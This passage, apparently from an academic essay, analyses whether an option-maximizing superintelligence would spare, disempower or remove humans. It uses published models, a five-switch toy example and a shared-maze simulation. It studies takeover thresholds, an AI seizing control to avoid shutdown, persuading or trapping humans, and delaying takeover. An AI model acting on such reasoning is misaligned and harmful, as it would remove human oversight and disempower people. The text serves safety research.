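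However, variety protects against mistakes only if the minds do not all make the same ones. Suppose the machine has a thousand AI advisers, and a flaw in their common design makes them all overlook a danger 5 percent of the time. Another thousand advisers of the same design would not help. But if human advisers noticed the danger in one out of ten of those cases, the failure rate would fall to 4.5 percent, even if the humans were far less capable in every other way.

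AIs that had developed separately on the Moon might also catch the mistake. But they might become powerful and pursue their own goals, so a machine that wanted to keep its options open would have reason to be wary of creating them. Humans would be safer advisers because they are weaker. Their independent view would be less useful if the machine had learned mostly from human writing, because it might then share many of their blind spots.

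### Variety without control

Advisers need some freedom in their daily lives, because people who live in identical cells and follow orders all day will not come up with much, but they do not need any say over what the machine does. The commenter on Dekan's post imagines an "alien zoo" of thousands of real planets, where real people live under a sky that is fake beyond a certain distance. A machine that wanted variety might prefer this to a single free humanity, whose technologies and customs tend to spread everywhere. It could set different conditions on each planet, some of which might be dreadful.

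Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that gives others real power, and so gives up a little control now, may have more options later. In an unpredictable world, they argue, agents that gain options by restricting others often end up with fewer possible futures, because cooperation can open up many that no agent could reach alone. Their argument applies to agents that are vulnerable, mortal and dependent on each other in a shared environment. A superintelligence with backups of itself and its own factories would depend on humans much less than humans depend on each other.

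### Problems nobody can foresee

The best reply to all these proposed substitutes is that nobody can know in advance what future problems will require. Scans and captive populations preserve only what their designers or keepers thought worth preserving. Heylighen lists things that might get in the way of a paperclip factory, from rust and termites to nesting birds and meteorites, and says the list has no end. If the machine cannot list its future problems, it cannot be sure that its copies of humanity contain everything it will need to solve them. It would have reason to leave the originals alive, because it could not bring back what it had failed to record.

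This argument gives the machine a serious reason not to exterminate humans, at least while it still knows little about them. But it is also a reason to keep beetles, coral reefs and dying languages, and it does not settle what the machine should do when it cannot keep everything. The land and energy that people use could support other things, such as new kinds of minds, which might also turn out to be needed for some future problem. The machine would have to estimate which was more likely to matter. As it learned more about people, it would also have less reason to think they held anything it had missed.

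Uncertainty about future problems favours human control only when the problem is a flaw in the machine's own judgement that people can see and it cannot. People would then need the power to overrule the machine, because it would use the same flawed judgement to decide whether to follow their advice. But they would sometimes overrule it when it was right, or because they wanted something other than more options for the machine. It would leave them that power only if it expected to gain more options from their corrections than it would lose from their interference.

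## Tegmark's argument that the machine would gain by removing us

Most arguments for preserving humans rest on living people having something that an option-maximizing machine would have reason to keep. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argues instead that the matter in people's bodies and surroundings could be put to better use. He thinks this is true for any goal that a superintelligence is sure to keep as it learns more, and concludes that the machine could do better by eliminating people. One goal he considers is maximizing causal entropy, the measure behind Wissner-Gross's much friendlier forecast.

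### Goals that survive new knowledge

A machine that learns more about the world may find that its goal makes no sense. Tegmark imagines programming one to maximize the number of human souls that reach heaven. It promotes compassion and church attendance until it learns enough about the brain to conclude that souls don't exist, which leaves it with nothing to maximize. He fears that a goal such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life might be just as undefined. Humans find things good, beautiful or meaningful because evolution gave them preferences that helped their ancestors reproduce. Nobody knows how to extend those words to every possible arrangement of the particles in the universe, since most arrangements contain no people, planets or stars.

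Tegmark then lists quantities that are probably definable in terms of particles alone: the share of matter in the form of a particular organism, causal entropy, the AI's ability to predict the future, the computing capacity of the universe, and the amount of consciousness, if consciousness is a measurable kind of integrated information. He argues that only goals stated in physical terms are guaranteed to stay well defined as the machine grows more intelligent. But humans are "a historical accident" and not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem. A machine with a rigorously defined goal could therefore achieve it more fully by eliminating us.

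Humans are the optimal solution to one problem on Tegmark's list, maximizing the share of matter in human form, although a machine could pursue that by growing tissue in vats. Causal entropy is less purely physical than energy or mass, because somebody has to choose the time horizon and the level of detail. If the machine discovered that the particles it had thought were smallest had parts, it would have to decide whether histories that differ only in those parts count as different. Physics would not settle that, so the goal could shift as the machine learned, as a goal about souls would. However, Tegmark's claim about humans hardly depends on these details, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if eight billion people, living as they do now, were the arrangement of matter that kept the most futures open.

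### The missing step

An old boiler is rarely the best heater that money can buy, but replacing it makes sense only if the savings exceed the price of the new one. Tegmark's conclusion needs a similar comparison. Let $G$ be the options that the machine would gain by turning what humans use to its own purposes, $L$ the options it would lose along with the humans, and $C$ the options it would use up in removing them, including any damage they did while resisting. Removing them pays only if

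$$G > L + C$$

If humans are not optimal, some other arrangement of the same matter would score higher. But the machine may not be able to reach that arrangement from the present one, and the gain may not outweigh what would be lost in making the change.

$L$ should include the solutions and variety found in living things, and perhaps human decisions too. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires would lean toward acts that give it more choices later. He also suggests that futures without humanity might contain fewer choices, because other thinking agents keep forcing one to make decisions. But having to make more decisions is different from being able to reach more futures. A chess player whose opponent goes home has no more moves to answer, and can now set up any position on the board. Empowerment and POWER would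 both rise in that case.

### Taking resources from a region that doesn't matter

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a model that supplies the missing comparison. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into separate regions. At each step an agent shares out its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's score is a sum over regions,

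$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same whatever state that region ends up in.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it takes to make them. Suppose such a plan exists in a region the agent is indifferent to, and the resources it yields would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region. The result also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to its score.

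So anyone who says that an indifferent machine would leave humans alone has to show that stripping the region where they live would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible for Earth, where a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. The living matter therefore holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. A machine that wanted energy would gain far more from the land than from the bodies on it, and it could get most of the land by crowding people into a small part of it.

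The model assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, that scores add up across regions, and that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do, even in regions where other agents live. Counting options in bits fits the second assumption quite well. If the machine can put one region into any of 8 states (3 bits) and another into any of 4 (2 bits), it can reach 32 combinations, which is 5 bits. If the machine's sensor leaves out the human region, the machine is indifferent to that region. If the sensor includes it, the machine values the region for the number of ways it could rearrange it, which is not what the inhabitants value about it.

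Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we learn little from these theorems, because we already knew that an agent that cares nothing for humans will treat them badly. He compares this to the way he grinds coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. He adds that designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. That would work for an agent whose preferences about regions can be adjusted, but a pure option-maximizer has no such weight, because it values a region only for the options it offers.

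Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent also differs from an option-maximizer in that it wants to spend the resources it takes. In their toy example, the "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip an intact bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the human region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit in the human region, or all but one.

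An option-maximizer would treat the same bits differently. Suppose there are only two bits, both set to 0, with one in the human region, and the machine starts with no energy. The table counts the configurations of the two bits that the machine could still reach, given enough time.

| What happens to the human bit | Configurations within the machine's reach |
|---|---|
| It stays intact, and only the machine can burn it | 6 |
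| The machine burns it now and keeps the energy | 3 |
| Humans burn it and use the energy themselves | 2 |

The machine does best to leave the human bit intact and prevent anyone else from burning it. If it can't keep people away from the bit, it does better to burn it first. By the same count, the machine does better to lock people out of their coal, forests or uranium than to consume these resources itself. Sunlight is different because leaving it unused doesn't save it for later.

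### Doubts about power-seeking

Some philosophers doubt that AI agents would seek power over humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that agents would want power badly enough to disempower humanity for it, not just that power would help with many goals. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

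This doubt mostly doesn't apply to an agent that wants options for their own sake, because such an agent seeks them by definition and has no other values to hold it back. The doubt does bear on whether anyone would build such an agent or train one by accident.

Gallow's point about losing other agents, which Thorstad also cites, bears on an option-maximizer because it concerns the size of $L$. So does Thorstad's example of "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it can move from any state to any other in one step. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that most goals favour going there, even if its states are only harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. Thorstad uses this example against the theorems, and has considerable sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's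 states are all much alike.

A pure option-maximizer might go to Dreamland, unless its measure treated Dreamland's states as the same. It might still seek power first, because Dreamland has to run on a physical machine. Every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so the option-maximizer would have reason to turn more and more matter into memory before it went in.

Tarsney raises a different problem, that "more power" often has no definite meaning. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of them an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the others equally likely, while the boost makes one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the others. If the agent hates one outcome and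 likes the other nine, the veto gives it a good outcome for certain, and the boost does so only 92 percent of the time. If it likes just one outcome, the boost gives it that outcome 25 percent of the time, and the veto only 11 percent.

An option-maximizer avoids this problem because its formula assigns a number to every situation. However, different formulas can rank the same two options in opposite orders. Empowerment is slightly higher with the veto (0.15 bits) than with the boost (0.13 bits). If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, POWER is slightly higher with the boost, at 0.57 compared with 0.55 for the veto.

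The disagreement disappears at absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever it wants, and empowerment and POWER are both at their maximum. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless they can expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying. The argument gives much less reason to expect power-seeking in a world of many rivals where nobody can get close to absolute power. If any agent has a good chance of getting that close, a superintelligence does, so Tarsney's doubts about power-seeking are weakest for a superintelligence, even one with ordinary goals.

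### When the machine's gain is a human loss

A machine can gain options without taking any from people. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too. Domination, Bales's word for illegitimate power over someone, always has a loser. Arguments about power-seeking show at most that machines would want power to do things, so we can't conclude directly from them that humans must lose whatever machines gain. The same caution applies to empowerment and POWER, which also measure what the machine can do.

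Tarsney makes a similar point with a group of friends ordering a pizza. If all of them would go along with whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one of them can be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others can't prevent it. A machine that wants to be able to bring about any outcome has the same conflict with humans over everything they might block. The conflict can be partial, unlike in a constant-sum game, where each side gains exactly what the other loses.

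Bales describes several ways in which a machine that becomes able to do more could leave people able to do less. Some resources are limited, so people can't have what the machine takes. Its projects may also make the planet less habitable, even if it isn't hostile to people. And it may want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that this last motive requires a machine in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. Even then, trade may serve it better than force, because people may retaliate against force. A superintelligence far above that zone would have little reason to control people, though it could still want the land they live on.

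The amount of resources a machine needs depends on how far its goal extends. A machine with a modest task needs modest resources, and Bales expects that it would leave people plenty. He worries more about goals with no limit in space or time, though he considers it an open question whether AI systems will have them. An option-maximizer with a long horizon has such a goal by design, since it can almost always gain more options.

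### Cheap to spare, but not free

Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, and a machine that can travel can find energy in plenty of other places. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to Frank Tipler the view that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They answer that better resources elsewhere are no reason to leave Earth's untouched, because the machine can take both.

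In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that a machine surrounding the Sun with collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give strangers $77 just because he can afford to. Humans couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. They would have to use it to produce something the machine valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

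How much an option-maximizer loses by leaving the gap depends on how its options grow with energy. If the number of states it can reach is proportional to its energy, it loses less than a billionth of a bit, and almost any use it had for living people would outweigh that. But if it turns its resources into memory, its options in bits grow in proportion to those resources. A machine that could otherwise build $10^{40}$ bits of memory (an invented figure) would lose about $4.5 \times 10^{30}$ of them, or more than $5 \times 10^{20}$ for every person alive. It is hard to see how people could add enough options to make up for that.

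The claim that sparing humans would take few resources also assumes that the machine already commands the Sun. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AIs would probably let humanity survive because doing so would take so little of what they have, but a commenter warns that in the short run a superintelligence might find it most efficient to convert the biosphere into computing hardware. The post also makes survival depend on AIs caring about humans at least slightly, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Another commenter points out that people spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of the AIs' resources would be enough to keep humanity going. A pure option-maximizer would lack even that slight concern, so it would spare people only if they added more to its options than the sunlight needed to sustain them.

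Even if the post is right, humans would be permanently disempowered, with a small part of the reachable universe while AIs took the rest. Bales considers a milder version in which people keep control of most of Earth's resources and AIs build a civilization across the galaxy. People would still run their own affairs on Earth but have no say in anything larger.

An option-maximizer with a small reason to keep people alive would need to leave them very little energy. As the MIRI essay notes, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Leaving people free would also put the machine at risk, because they could sabotage it or build a rival. Bales suggests that humans might keep Earth if they had weapons destructive enough to make taking it too risky, but an option-maximizer would then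 have a strong reason to find a way to disarm them.

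## A five-switch example in which the answer changes

A room has five two-way switches. A machine controls three of them and a human controls the other two. The machine can leave the human alone or take over the human's switches, and it does whichever gives it more options. This example was invented for this text, and small changes to it reverse the machine's choice.

Empowerment measures, in bits, how many settings the machine can bring about. The machine controls three of the five switches, which have 8 possible settings, or 3 bits. While the human controls the other two, they add nothing to the machine's empowerment, however often the human flips them. A takeover that is certain to succeed would give the machine all five switches, which have 32 possible settings, or 5 bits, so it would gain 2 bits.

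Suppose that a failed attempt leaves the machine with 0 bits, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to an agent's death. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt gives the machine $5p$ bits on average. That is more than the 3 bits it already has if $p$ is above 60 percent. A machine that averaged the number of settings instead of bits would compare $32p + (1-p)$ with 8, and would attack if $p$ were above about 23 percent. Averaging bits makes the machine more cautious because it would lose three bits by falling from 8 settings to 1 but gain only two by rising from 8 to 32.

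Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so the machine has its five bits as soon as it can override the human, even if it never touches the human's switches. The human might go on flipping two switches every day without noticing any change.

### Fighting, bargaining and persuading

The 60 percent threshold assumes that the machine wins all five switches undamaged. If the fight destroys one of them, the machine has only 4 bits after winning, and the threshold rises to 75 percent. If the fight destroys two, the machine ends up with the 3 bits it started with, so it has no reason to attack even if it is certain to win. A human who could credibly threaten to wreck both of their own switches would be safe from this machine.

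The two sides might also make a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model in which war destroys a fraction $d$ of what the two sides are fighting over and the winner takes the rest. A side with a chance $p$ of winning expects a share of $p(1-d)$. If the machine has an 80 percent chance of winning and a fight would destroy one of the five switches, the machine can expect 3.2 switches from fighting and the human 0.8. If the human hands over one switch instead, the machine has four and the human has one, so both do better than by fighting. The deal would also last as long as a fight would still destroy a switch, because a machine with four switches could not end up with more by fighting.

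Goldstein expects such deals to fail unusually often between humans and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. And an AI that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms. In the example, once the machine can win without damage, it has a reason to take the last switch. Goldstein's analysis covers AIs of roughly human-level power and excludes those dramatically stronger, because conflict does less damage as the gap in power widens. A superintelligence that was sure to win without damage would have no reason to leave the human any switch.

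The machine could also gain options by persuasion, without a fight. If the human follows its advice about each switch nine times out of ten, each of those switches gives the machine 0.53 bits. Its total rises to 4.06 bits, and that increase is more than half of what it would gain by taking over. A human who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would give it the full two bits, because it could reverse its advice.

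### Switches that the human has yet to invent

With only five switches, neither side can gain one unless the other loses it. Salge and colleagues report that agents sharing a world sometimes compete this way, but that in other settings each can pursue its own empowerment and all end up with plenty of it.

Suppose a free human invents one new switch for the machine every ten steps, but stops if the machine takes over. If we count unfinished switches as fractions of a bit, a machine that leaves the human alone has $3 + T/10$ bits at horizon $T$, while one that takes over has 5. Taking over therefore gives the machine more options only if it looks fewer than 20 steps ahead.

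Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about a superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape. It can take everything at once, after which people produce little, or tax them lightly enough that they keep producing. In an invented example, taking everything brings 10 units now and 2 in each later period, while taxing brings 6 in every period. Taxing then brings at least as much total discounted value for any machine with a discount factor of at least 0.5. Thompson argues that a machine with backups and no natural lifespan would probably be patient enough to prefer taxing, and warns that building short-sighted AIs for safety could backfire.

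But the patient machine in Thompson's model still takes what it can, and it never trades fairly because taxing always gains it more. The machine with the switches could do the same by seizing one of the human's two switches, if the human went on inventing with the other. It would then have $4 + T/10$ bits, which is more than it would get by leaving the human alone at any horizon, and more than it would get from a full takeover beyond 10 steps.

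The result also depends on how much a captive human would invent. If captives invent at half the rate of free people, taking over wins at any horizon below 40 steps. At nine tenths of the free rate, it wins below 200. If captives invent as much as free people, taking over always wins. Thompson points out that people can refuse to produce, and a machine cannot steal what does not yet exist. But he also allows that a patient machine might enslave people and give them food, healthcare and education for as long as this raised their output, which would preserve them but leave them completely disempowered.

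### When the machine learns to invent

Now suppose that a machine that has taken over learns to invent switches as fast as the human does, starting at step $L$. From then on it has $5 + (T-L)/10$ bits. The table compares its options in bits.

| Horizon | Human left alone | Takeover, machine never invents | Takeover, machine invents from step 10 | Takeover, machine invents from step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
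| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 13 | 5 | 14 | 10 |

In the long run, taking over is ahead by $2 - L/10$ bits. If the machine learns by step 10 ($L = 10$), taking over ends one bit ahead, and for any $L$ below 20, taking over is ahead at every horizon. If the machine learns only at step 50, leaving the human alone ends three bits ahead. So a long horizon protects the human only if the human is hard to replace, which in this example means $L$ is above 20.

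Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find the same weakness in a model where AI systems evolve by natural selection, without any planning by the machines. AIs that help people can spread if people preferentially restore them after failures that hit many copies at once. Once AIs can restore themselves well enough, selection stops favouring helpfulness, even if people identify the helpful AIs perfectly. The AIs may also invest in becoming independent. The machine with the switches has a similar incentive, since learning ten steps sooner is worth one more bit to it after a takeover.

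These figures assume that the machine's inventions *replace* the human's. Suppose instead that the machine learns at step $L$ whether or not it takes over, and that its inventions *add* to the human's. Both plans then gain the same $(T-L)/10$ bits, and leaving the human alone is better beyond 20 steps, however soon the machine learns. Thompson gives a reason to expect this. Even a machine that is better than people at everything might leave simpler work to them, because its computing time has more valuable uses. But that reason concerns only the machine's time, and people also take up land and energy. If the machine could use these to make more than one switch every ten steps, keeping the human would leave it with fewer options. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that a powerful agent indifferent to the region where humans live would trade with them only while it gained more from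 trade than from taking their resources.

The machine could also leave the human free, collect the new switches, and take over just before the horizon. This would give it $5 + T/10$ bits, more than it would get by taking over now or by never taking over. A machine with a fixed horizon would do this. If the horizon moved forward with each step, the machine would keep putting off the takeover because it would never reach the last moment. The human would then stay free only while the inventions continued and the machine remained confident that it could take over later.

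### The danger of being switched off

A long horizon can also favor disempowering the human. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a machine that earns the same reward at every step until humans shut it down. It can end that risk with a takeover that always succeeds but carries a one-time penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, the machine would accept a penalty of up to about 49 steps' worth of reward. With a factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance, it would accept less than four. With a factor of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance, it would not take over even if there were no penalty.

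Thompson's patient machine spares people because they produce things useful to it, while Saklakov's overthrows them because they contribute nothing except the risk of shutdown. Real people might well both produce useful things and pose that risk.

Suppose the human keeps inventing but also has a 1 percent chance per step of switching the machine off permanently, and that a takeover is sure to succeed and removes this risk. At a horizon of $T$ steps, leaving the human alone is now worth $(3 + T/10) \times 0.99^T$ bits on average. This peaks at about 4.95 bits near step 70, so taking over, which is worth 5 bits, is better at every horizon. If the chance of shutdown is half a percent, leaving the human alone is better at horizons from 28 to 452 steps and taking over is better at shorter and longer ones, so the human is safe only from a moderately far-sighted machine.

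### Which switches count, and for whom

The next table goes back to five switches, with no inventions, no shutdowns and a takeover that is certain to succeed. Only the quantity the machine maximizes changes from row to row.

| What the machine maximizes | Human left alone | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of all five switches that it can bring about (bits) | 3 | 5 |
| Settings of its own three switches (bits) | 3 | 3 |
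| Settings of all five that anybody can bring about (bits) | 5 | 5 |
| Machine's bits plus human's bits | 5 | 5 |
| Square root of machine's bits plus square root of human's | 3.15 | 2.24 |
| Human's bits only | 2 | 0 |

A machine whose sensor covers only its own three switches gains no options by taking over, so even a slight disadvantage would deter it. This result comes entirely from the narrow sensor. If the sensor also covered the human's switches, the machine would gain options by taking control of them. It would have no more options while the human controlled them, just as sensing the box in Salge and colleagues' grid makes no difference to an agent that can't push it. However, the narrow sensor also gives the machine no reason to avoid destroying the human's switches.

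Counting the settings that *anybody* can bring about gives 32 whether or not the machine seizes the human's switches, because the count ignores who controls each switch. A machine maximizing this count would avoid smashing the human's switches, which would leave only 8 settings, but would be indifferent to seizing them. Causal path entropy is similarly insensitive to who controls the switches.

The plain sum is the same with or without a takeover, because a bit counts equally whoever has it and a takeover only moves two bits from the human to the machine. If the human invents anything at all while free and nothing in captivity, the sum is higher when the human stays free.

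Taking square roots breaks the tie even without inventions, because someone's first bits then count for more than later ones. The human's loss of both bits lowers the score by 1.41, and the machine's gain of the same two raises it by only 0.50. This protection fails if the takeover also lets the machine build five more switches. The machine would then have 10 bits, whose square root is 3.16, and the takeover would score slightly higher than no takeover. Counting only the human's options removes the machine's gain from the calculation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops an objective of this kind that combines the power of many people fairly.

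All these counts treat every switch as equally important. Suppose that the human's two switches control a city's water and electricity. A machine that maximized the sum of square roots could take them and give the human two hall light switches in exchange, and the score would still be 3.15. Each light switch counts as a full bit, even though a second one is no use to a human who needs water. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an agent's possible goals are unevenly spread, a state with high empowerment may not help the agent achieve them at all.

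## A simulated maze shared by a human and a far-sighted AI

The five-switch example fixes in advance what a machine gains by a takeover, but in a simulation, an AI can work out for itself what a human's position is worth to it. In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Harris and Simon Suo (simonsdsuo) simulated a human and an AI moving around the same small grid and measured how each agent's POWER depends on both agents' positions. Their results are also relevant to Turner and colleagues' conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

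### A human who learns first and then stops

The human first learns the best way to behave for each of many randomly drawn goals while the AI moves at random, as if the AI were still part of nature. The two researchers then freeze the human's behaviour, draw a goal for the AI, and let the AI find the best response to the frozen human. They reason that humans learn so much faster than evolution works that nature seems to stand still to them, and that humans would likewise seem to stand still to a powerful AI. Freezing also avoids a technical problem. If both agents kept adapting to each other, their POWER would depend on which equilibrium they reached, and many games have more than one.

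The human's POWER and the AI's POWER are

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \gamma, \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right]$$

$$\text{POWER}_A(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_A^{\pi_A}(s \mid \gamma, \pi_H) - R_A(s)\right]$$

Here $R_H$ and $R_A$ are the two agents' goals, $\pi_H$ is the human's frozen policy for its goal, and $\pi_A$ is the AI's best response. The other symbols are as in the single-agent formula, except that each $V$ now depends on both agents' policies and the average is over pairs of goals. The human's policy was the best available only before the AI began to pursue its own goals, so $\text{POWER}_H$ measures how well that old policy serves the human in a world the AI has adapted to.

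A state consists of both agents' positions, so a 3 by 3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states. Each agent has a separate random reward between 0 and 1 for every state. When the AI moves, the rewards within the human's reach change, even if the human stays put.

### Nine cells and two agents

When the two agents have identical goals, they have the same POWER in all 81 states, because they always receive the same reward at the same moment. The human's POWER is highest when both are in the centre. If only one can be there, the human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are reversed (0.914). An AI that shares the human's goal and has already adapted to the human's habits makes better use of a good position than the human does.

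If the two agents' goals are independent, the human has the most POWER when it stands in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The human has less POWER the more options the AI has, but the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is. Across all states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, where −1 would mean that states with more POWER for one agent always had proportionally less for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", since neither agent has a goal that involves harming the other.

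The source of the conflict is easiest to see when both agents care only about the next reward. If the human has two possible moves and the AI can only stand still, the human picks the better of two random rewards, which averages 0.67. If the AI also has two moves, each of the human's moves can lead to either of two rewards, and the AI decides which for reasons unrelated to what the human wants. The human can then only pick the move with the higher average reward, which lowers the expected reward to 0.62. The AI's POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and it would rise just as much if the human had ten moves, because the AI knows which one the human will make.

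So the AI harms the human here by being active and unpredictable, without taking anything. The harm also depends on how the researchers draw the goals. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither would affect the other and the correlation would be exactly zero. The researchers' choice is reasonable, since real people care what a powerful AI near them is doing, but it builds some of the conflict into the setup.

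Giving the agents partly shared goals reduces the conflict. Suppose both agents get the same goal with some probability and independent goals otherwise. On the 3 by 3 grid, this probability, which is also the correlation between their rewards, has to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their POWER rises to zero. The threshold depends on how one mixes the goals. A high correlation between rewards can also be misleading, because the AI would aim for the few outcomes it likes best, and those might be the ones the human likes least.

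### The dead end

The larger world is a maze of 31 cells, with junctions, corridors and dead ends. If the two agents can share a cell, there are 31 × 31 = 961 states. Harris and Suo also ran a version in which the agents cannot share a cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 states and means that an agent standing in a corridor blocks it. The agents have independent goals throughout. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's.

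| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents can pass through each other, short-sighted ones behave much as they do on the small grid. With the human in one position, its POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor right beside it and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction, where the AI has more moves. When the agents can block each other, the order reverses, and the human's POWER is 0.640 with the AI beside it and 0.651 with the AI at the junction. Blocking the human also lowers the AI's POWER, so both agents have more POWER when they keep apart. This is why conflict between short-sighted agents is milder when they can't share a cell.

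The ban makes the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. A dead-end corridor lies at the upper right of the maze, and the human has little POWER when it is inside and the AI is close enough to shut it in. The AI's POWER is highest in these same states, with the human in one of two vulnerable cells and the AI two steps from where it could block the way out. Being able to trap the human was useful, on average, for the goals that the researchers drew at random, though nobody programmed the AI to do so or gave it that goal.

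Trapping the human is probably useful because the AI's rewards depend on both agents' positions. If the AI's goal favours an arrangement with the human in the corridor, it can maintain that arrangement by standing at the exit so the human cannot leave. The trapped human is preserved but disempowered. The maze cannot be used to test whether an AI would also hurt the human, because neither agent can hurt the other.

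Harris and Suo noticed that the advantage of these blocking positions appears fairly abruptly, somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9. They were surprised by this, and they report it as an observation without publishing the data. An example with invented numbers shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose that an AI can get a reward of 0.8 at every step by ignoring the human. Alternatively, it can spend four steps at 0.5 getting into position and then collect 0.95 at every step by keeping the human in. Blocking is better if

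$$0.5 + 0.45\,\gamma^4 > 0.8$$

which holds for any discount factor above about 0.904. Just below that, the AI has no use for the trap, and just above it, the AI sets the trap. Other goals would have other thresholds, and averaging over many goals should smooth the change, so the abruptness that the researchers saw still needs an explanation.

The trap does not show that far-sighted AIs are generally worse for humans, because a longer horizon does not make the correlation more negative in either version of the maze. The correlation weakens from −0.54 to −0.32 when the agents can pass through each other, and stays at −0.45 when they can block each other. Far-sightedness matters because it lets the AI exploit a feature of the world that a short-sighted AI would overlook, so how much harm follows depends on whether the world has such features. The real world has many, including ports, power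 grids and payment systems.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Two agents can disagree completely about which states are better even if the best is worth hardly more than the worst. POWER varies less between states for far-sighted agents that can always go back, so conflict between them may involve smaller differences in POWER than conflict between short-sighted ones. An average over the whole maze can also obscure a serious conflict in one part of it. For example, two friends who build together in the video game Minecraft mostly gain from each other's options, but only one of them can mine a particular block of gold.

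The evidence comes from very few worlds. Harris and Suo ran hundreds of experiments but describe only a handful. They call their results existence proofs, not a systematic investigation, though they think misalignment by default is fairly robust. All the goals they describe have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they note that real rewards are sparser, and that a few outcomes often matter far more than the rest. They did not test the effect of sparser rewards. An AI that cared about only one or two arrangements might ignore the human most of the time, but try much harder to hold the human in place when the human's position mattered.

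### When one player's gain must be another's loss

Some games make conflict over POWER unavoidable. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, $c$. midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, define the POWER of player $i$ in a game as

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

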